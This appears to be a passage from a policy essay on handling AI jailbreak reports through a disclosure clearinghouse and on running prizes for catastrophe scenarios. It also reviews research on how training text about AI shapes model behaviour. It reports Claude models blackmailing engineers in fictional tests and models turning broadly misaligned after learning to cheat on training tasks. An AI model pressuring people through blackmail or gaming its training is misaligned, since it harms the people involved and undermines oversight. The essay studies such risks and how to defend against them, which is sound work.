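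Regulators therefore need a safe way to receive these reports. To prove that a biological safeguard fails, an employee may have to show someone the evidence, and an attorney general's ordinary complaints inbox is a poor place to send it. The employee could send a description that leaves out the hazardous text, and the regulator could then ask CAISI or the EU's AI Office to examine the original.

### The proposed clearinghouse

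Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of this work. Researchers and users could send it jailbreaks year-round. It would grade them by a common standard, with outside specialists judging dangerous answers, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also host shared data for training classifiers. After a limited embargo, the finder would get public credit and a bounty funded by participating developers. The clearinghouse would publish how often each model fails and how long each company takes to fix it.

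Several existing or proposed bodies would do part of the job.

| Body | Who can report | Who receives the finding | What the public learns | Who pays the finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Affected vendors | A public note, usually with credit | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Six member companies | Other members | Occasional progress updates | Nobody |
| Government process proposed by CNAS | Not specified | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | What officials authorise | Not specified |
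| Clearinghouse | Researchers and users, after vetting | Affected developers and government bodies | Credited disclosure and statistics | Participating developers |

CERT/CC is the closest model and already handles jailbreaks. But it normally publishes, and its 2025 note on Inception describes in general terms how two jailbreaks work. Publishing that description was defensible because the vendors had already acted on the methods, but it wouldn't be for a CBRN jailbreak. CERT/CC also leaves decisions about payment to others.

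The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee that the agreement lets these companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole argued that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the companies have already agreed on terms and their staff know one another.

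But an outside finder can't use the agreement, and SpaceXAI isn't a member. It is also unclear how much the members use the agreement, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures. A clearinghouse could handle an outsider's report and use the Forum to reach the right people at the six companies.

The law may discourage sharing too. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control rules, and on whether information they give the government voluntarily could become public. After the order on Claude Fable 5, which applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff, a company might reasonably hesitate to send a powerful jailbreak to a rival's office in another country. An official exemption for sharing safeguard flaws would have few drawbacks and help any version of the scheme.

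CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to grade jailbreaks, receive the reports and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Unlike a clearinghouse, officials can compel a company to act. However, a foreign researcher may not want to give a cyber jailbreak to a spy agency, and a finder who saw what happened to Fable 5 may worry that a modest report will get a product shut down. If only officials could authorise publication, they could also hide their own failures.

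AISI shows that a government body can share some results without running the whole system. Its testers work directly with developers, and CNAS notes that Anthropic included some of their findings in its documentation for Fable 5. AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. From those times, readers can judge how much effort the safeguard withstood, while the published details give attackers very little help. AISI has been more open with its research, and in February 2026 it published a new automated attack method that, according to CNAS, made jailbreaks easier to find. Developers everywhere could study the method, but so could attackers, so even an expert public body needs someone outside the research team to review what it publishes.

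A clearinghouse would keep dangerous findings in one place, so a thief could steal them all in a single break-in. Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant show that a trusted insider is enough. Each extra copy of a method also adds risk. If each store has a 1% chance of a breach in a year, a method kept by one company has a 1% chance of leaking that way, but a method kept by six developers and a clearinghouse has about a 7% chance. The clearinghouse should therefore delete the hazardous parts once each affected developer has confirmed that it has them, and keep only a summary and a hash. Developers will still have to store the full method because they need it for regression tests.

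Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. This check seems misplaced, because the sender already has the method, and refusing an anonymous report only keeps it from the people who could fix the flaw. It would be better to accept reports from anyone and require identification only before paying senders a bounty or sharing other people's findings with them. An anonymous finder could post a hash of the report when submitting it and use that to claim credit later. The strictest checks should apply to the clearinghouse and developer staff who read the reports.

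A clearinghouse may find it hard to include some developers. A jailbreak might work on a Chinese company's model as well as on Claude, but export rules might forbid sending the method to that company. The clearinghouse may then only be able to send a notice that leaves out the method.

Each developer benefits when the others fund a bounty, so each would like to contribute as little as possible. One solution is for every participating developer to pay a fixed price, say $10,000, for each method that defeats its model. Developers with weak safeguards would then pay most often. A finder would earn $10,000 for a jailbreak that worked on one model and $60,000 for one that worked on six, and so would have a reason to test every participating developer's model.

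Those developers would also have the strongest reason to stay out. A separate membership fee based on revenue could cover the running costs. Developers should commit to paying it for several years, so that none could threaten to withdraw after an embarrassing grade. Governments could also make joining a condition of their contracts. If a company still refused, the clearinghouse could send it serious reports anyway and publish how long it took to answer.

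## Prizes for catastrophe scenarios

A clearinghouse can pay for a jailbreak because its staff can run the prompt and see whether the safeguard fails. They can't test a catastrophe scenario this way, and often no single organisation has a reason to pay for the warning or a duty to act on it. If the disaster hasn't happened, the scenario may be wrong, the disaster may still be coming, or someone may have prevented it by acting on the warning.

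A contest that rewards the most convincing entry can also end up paying people to write instructions for causing harm. A judge learns little from an entry that says only that AI could help start a bank run. Spelling out the steps would make the entry more convincing, but would also help anyone who wanted to try it.

### What past contests asked for and got

OpenAI ran a scenario contest in late 2023, described in its *Preparedness Challenge* (2023). Entrants had to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to the company's text, image and speech models, and describe the "most unique, while still being probable" catastrophic misuse. They sent short summaries and a PDF of up to three pages. Up to ten winners would get $25,000 each in API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models. The company promised to publish novel ideas and said it would look for recruits among the best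 entrants.

OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages, according to its *Frontier risk and preparedness*. It graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the potential damage, and the best ones included proofs of concept. These criteria make sense for finding serious threats, but they also reward entrants for making a scenario more destructive and easier to carry out. OpenAI was more careful in its announcement, which lists nine winners by name and one-line title, on subjects such as financial crises and tampering with patients' medication, but leaves out the methods.

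Roughly 70% of entrants wrote about persuasion, including radicalisation and political influence. OpenAI may have encouraged this, since its entry form gave the example of persuading infrastructure workers to install malware. None of the nine listed titles is about political influence, so most entrants seem to have chosen a topic too crowded for them to win.

OpenAI says the contest helped it find new types of risk and improve its testing. It doesn't say which tests or safeguards changed, how many of the submitted ideas its staff already knew, or whether it hired anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether the $250,000 in credits was well spent.

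OpenAI's next large contest was closer to a bug bounty. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and offered ten prizes of $50,000 for finding flaws in the smaller one, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, noted that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and the organisers encouraged entrants to put their code in a public repository. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a Munich research centre whose team finished in the top 20 of a field of over 600.

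Entrants could demonstrate these flaws on their own computers, so judges could check their claims. But the weights were already public, so the main benefit had to come from making later models safer, and there is no public measure of how much the contest did that.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, instead held a contest for new arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe was. The contest drew 135 entries, with prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 (Schukraft, 2023). Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report the institute had already published. Paying for finished work avoids attracting speculative entries, though it can't persuade anyone to keep a finding private. The contest had a clear test of usefulness because its judges were the people whose decisions the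 entries were meant to change.

No large public prize for threat models alone seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026.

### How the rules shape the entries

The economics of innovation contests helps predict what a scenario prize would attract. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) points out that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 101 good ones. With more entrants, each is less likely to win and so may try less hard, but their ideas are more varied.

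Their model of an "ideation project", such as designing a logo, fits scenarios best. The value of an entry is

*v* = *β* + *r*(*e*) + *ε*,

where *β* is the expertise all entrants share, *r*(*e*) is the improvement from effort *e*, and *ε* is how well the idea happens to match the sponsor's taste. Entrants learn *ε* only when the judges decide. In a scenario contest, therefore, part of what looks like quality is the judges' opinion of which disasters are plausible.

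*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined how the number of entrants affected 9,661 contests on 645 problems at TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to write algorithms. Adding competitors lowered scores in general, but raised the best score on problems that, like catastrophe scenarios, drew on several fields and had no established approach.

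The most skilled people may also be less discouraged by competition. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, examines 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment. Most of the 2,775 contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which corrects an error in Terwiesch and Xu's theory, explains that a larger field raises the score needed to win, so some experts work harder. However, these contestants had already chosen to compete, and a virologist with better-paid work may never enter.

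Opening a contest to everyone doesn't guarantee that someone will find the scenario that matters. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people who each decide whether searching is worth the effort. Suppose that each searcher has a 10% chance of finding the scenario, the prize is $25,000, and even the easiest search takes $1,000 worth of someone's time. Only about 22 people will search, and the chance that anyone finds the scenario levels off at about 89%, however many people the organiser invites. Inviting more people can even lower that chance, because the added competition discourages others from searching. The ceiling disappears only if some people would search unpaid. When the scenarios involve mass harm, those volunteers may include both dedicated safety researchers and people whom no organiser should encourage.

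*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models entrants who can keep looking for a better idea. If *N* entrants each pay *c* per idea and the best idea wins *W*, each entrant stops on finding an idea in the top *Nc*/*W* of the distribution. With a $100,000 prize and a cost of $500 per idea, two entrants would each hold out for the top 1% and go through 100 ideas on average. Twenty entrants would each settle for the top 10% and go through ten on average. The average total is 200 ideas either way, but the winning idea would rank about 1 in 300 with two entrants and about 1 in 210 with twenty.

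Two careful searchers therefore do better than a larger field if they have unlimited time. A larger field can be best when there is a deadline and a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest. Scenario contests usually meet both conditions, so an organiser who cared only about the winning entry would invite many people. But the most extreme idea is also likely to be the most dangerous to spread, and entrants still know the ideas that didn't win, so organisers have good reason to invite fewer people than the model suggests.

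Splitting the prize has limited drawbacks. Gersbach and colleagues find that a single prize gives the best chance of a find, though not always the best value for the sponsor. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, the split among the higher ranks makes no difference as long as last place earns nothing. With ten winners, ten people also stand to lose money if they break an embargo.

Judging errors probably do more damage. Korpeoglu (2015) treats the organiser's subjective taste as one reason entrants can't predict their results. Suppose the quality of 100 entries follows a bell curve, and a single judge's errors vary as much as the quality does. The top-scoring entry will then be about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, while the best entry will be about 2.5 better. Averaging the scores of four independent judges raises the 1.8 to 2.2, but it also means three more people could leak a hazardous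 scenario.

### How scenarios spread

Publishing a list of winners creates an attention hazard, because it tells attackers which of hundreds of amateur suggestions the experts found most convincing.

Scenarios can also influence people who mean no harm. The LessWrong post *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how rival states could deter one another from dangerous AI projects. The paper's proposal works only if governments come to accept its description of their situation. A scenario about a rival's secret AI weapon could similarly persuade a government to start its own programme. Judges should therefore consider whether a scenario might lead well-meaning people to imitate it, as well as whether someone might use it to cause harm.

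Published scenarios could also influence AI models, since developers train them on text from the internet. If that text is full of AI systems that deceive people, a model may learn to deceive people too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. Some were trained on ordinary web text, and others on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more versions got extra documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The table shows how often they chose the bad action before any training as assistants.

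| What the model read about AI | Situations covered by the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Extra bad examples did modest harm, and only in situations like those in the documents. Good examples helped much more. After assistant training, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues caution that their models were far behind the leading ones and that two-way choices are a simple test. They also trained each version only once.

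In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test with a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on 340 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the same documents, and then trained it to reason. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the documents about good and bad behaviour still had the expected effects, though smaller ones. Neither set made a clear difference in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent. On one test of concern for human welfare, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour, and OpenAI has no good explanation for this.

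Anthropic's results give more reason to worry about existing text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had left gaps, where the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from its initial training text, probably including science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

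Other experiments suggest that these effects can be shallow. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used 190 million tokens to teach a model to follow a charter when assigning ships to trade routes. After further training on examples that fitted either motive, the model chose the charter over profit 90% of the time. When 2% of those examples favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave models documents that presented cheating on training tasks as acceptable, hoping to keep cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. The models spoke more favourably of cheating, but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat.

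The AI Futures Project has a stake in the question because it wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it predicts that later training will increasingly determine a model's values, making models less prone to imitate characters they have read about. OpenAI's experiment supports this prediction, but Anthropic's partly contradicts it.

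The most relevant experiment for a contest like OpenAI's in 2023, which asked how people might misuse AI, tested how descriptions of users affect a model. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on matched documents that gave different accounts of why people use chatbots. The copy trained on documents saying that most users exploit others attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a game with stakes that looked real, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The model's beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up 1% of the training text. Training on texts about misaligned AI had different effects, so filtering out stories of rogue AI wouldn't remove this influence.

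These experiments used far more text than a contest would produce. Three hundred entries of three pages each come to roughly 600,000 tokens, while Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion. News coverage and imitators could multiply a contest's output, but probably not by 9,000. The possible effect of a scenario in training data is therefore a weak reason to keep it secret, though it does justify writing the scenario up carefully. An organiser can say how rare such attackers are and describe what a well-behaved AI system would do in the same situation.

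### A contest with split payment

Suppose an organiser has $500,000, as in the Kaggle contest, and wants scenarios that somebody can act on. Entrants first send an abstract of up to 200 words. It names the kind of harm, the organisation that could reduce it and what that organisation should do differently, but leaves out operational detail. Entrants don't need a longer account at this stage. Anyone who wants to be able to prove they had the idea first can post a sealed claim of the abstract.

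Two vetted judges read each abstract. They may ask for more detail only if it could change a decision, such as whether a developer delays a release or a government funds a vaccine, and they must write down that decision before asking. If 300 abstracts arrive, the judges might ask 30 entrants for full accounts and accept ten scenarios. If each judge spends ten minutes on each abstract, and three readers each spend three hours on each full account, this takes about 370 hours.

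If three readers each have a 1% chance of leaking a scenario, the chance of a leak is about 3%. By the earlier search test, if attackers have a 1% chance of thinking of the scenario themselves, a countermeasure has to work about 75% of the time. The judges should therefore not ask for the details of a danger that nobody has any prospect of reducing.

The organiser pays $40,000 for each accepted scenario, with $10,000 due on acceptance and $30,000 when a 12-month embargo ends. Like brokers' instalments, the delayed payment gives the finder a reason to stay quiet. A workable countermeasure earns another $20,000, also paid after the embargo. Ten awards and three countermeasure bonuses cost $460,000. The remaining $40,000 pays $2,000 each to the 20 people who supplied detail but didn't win, if they keep the embargo too.

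After 12 months the organiser publishes a version that the judges have cleared and credits the finder by name. Hazardous details stay under managed access. The finder gets the money whether or not anyone has dealt with the danger. If the organiser wants more time, it pays the finder another $10,000 for each extra six months, which discourages delay.

Entrants who send the same scenario split the award equally. This removes the rush to be first, and nobody gains by getting a friend to send a copy. Duplicates are also useful evidence, because if five entrants had the same idea independently, an attacker could probably have it too.

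Now take an entrant whose scenario the judges have just accepted. The $10,000 is already hers, so only later payments affect her choice. Let *E* be the delayed payment, *n* the number of people sharing it, *B* the bonus and *b* her chance of earning it. Let *t* be the chance that the organiser pays as promised, *K* the value of credit after the embargo, and *X* what she would gain by publishing now. Keeping quiet is the better choice when

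*t*(*E*/*n* + *bB*) + *K* > *X*.

Suppose she has a 30% chance of winning the bonus, is 95% sure she can trust the organiser, and values the later credit at $5,000. Publishing now would bring attention worth $15,000 to her career.

| Terms | Keeping the embargo | Publishing early |
|---|---|---|
| Split payment, no duplicate | $39,200 | $15,000 |
| Split payment, shared with one other entrant | $24,950 | $15,000 |
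| Whole $40,000 paid on acceptance | $10,700 | $15,000 |

If the organiser paid the whole award on acceptance, the entrant would do better to publish. Delaying only part of it makes keeping quiet the better choice for her, even if up to five others had the same idea. Delaying all of it would give her a stronger reason to keep quiet, but would deter people who need the money sooner or don't trust the organiser to pay.

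### Where the scheme fails

If somebody offers the entrant $100,000 for the story, the delayed payment would have to exceed $94,000 to keep her from selling it. The organiser can't know in advance which winner will get such an offer, so it would have to promise that much to all ten, or more than $940,000 in total. Even then, she could secretly sell the details to a government or a criminal and still collect the delayed payment a year later. Splitting the prize into two payments deters only publication. To prevent anything worse, such as a secret sale, the organiser has to rely on the law, the winner's conscience and a careful choice of whom to ask for details.

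**Rejected entrants.** An entrant who supplied detail and lost has only $2,000 at stake, far less than the $15,000 that attention might bring. The other 270 have nothing at stake. Most of their ideas will be familiar or implausible, but the judges may turn down a frightening scenario because nobody can do anything about it. Paying its finder a large sum for silence would encourage others to think up more such scenarios. Limiting the contest to areas where defenders have real options is safer, because fewer people would then spend months on dangers without a remedy.

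**Biased judges.** A judge from an AI company may dislike scenarios that call for delaying its product, while a biosecurity specialist may find biological threats more plausible than financial ones. Averaging scores doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. The organiser can draw judges from different fields, exclude anyone whose employer would have to act on the entries, and publish the number of entries and awards by topic. It can also mix in a few abstracts based on past incidents, with the names changed, to test whether the judges recognise real dangers.

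A prize for catastrophe scenarios could attract invented dangers, because an AI model can write a plausible abstract for a few cents. A 1% chance of a $40,000 award is worth $400, so one person could profitably send thousands of abstracts. Every thousand extra abstracts would take the judges about 330 hours to read. A limit of two entries per person and a refundable $50 deposit would prevent most of these entries, though the deposit would make entering harder for people without much money.

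A skilled writer with one false but alarming idea is harder to screen out. The organiser could require each finalist to name a claim that the scenario depends on and that someone can check with harmless materials. The claim might be about how quickly a supplier notices a suspicious order, for example. If it were false, the finalist would lose the second payment. A scenario that depends on how a government would behave in a crisis may have no claim that can be checked this way, so the judges would have to decide whether they believe it.
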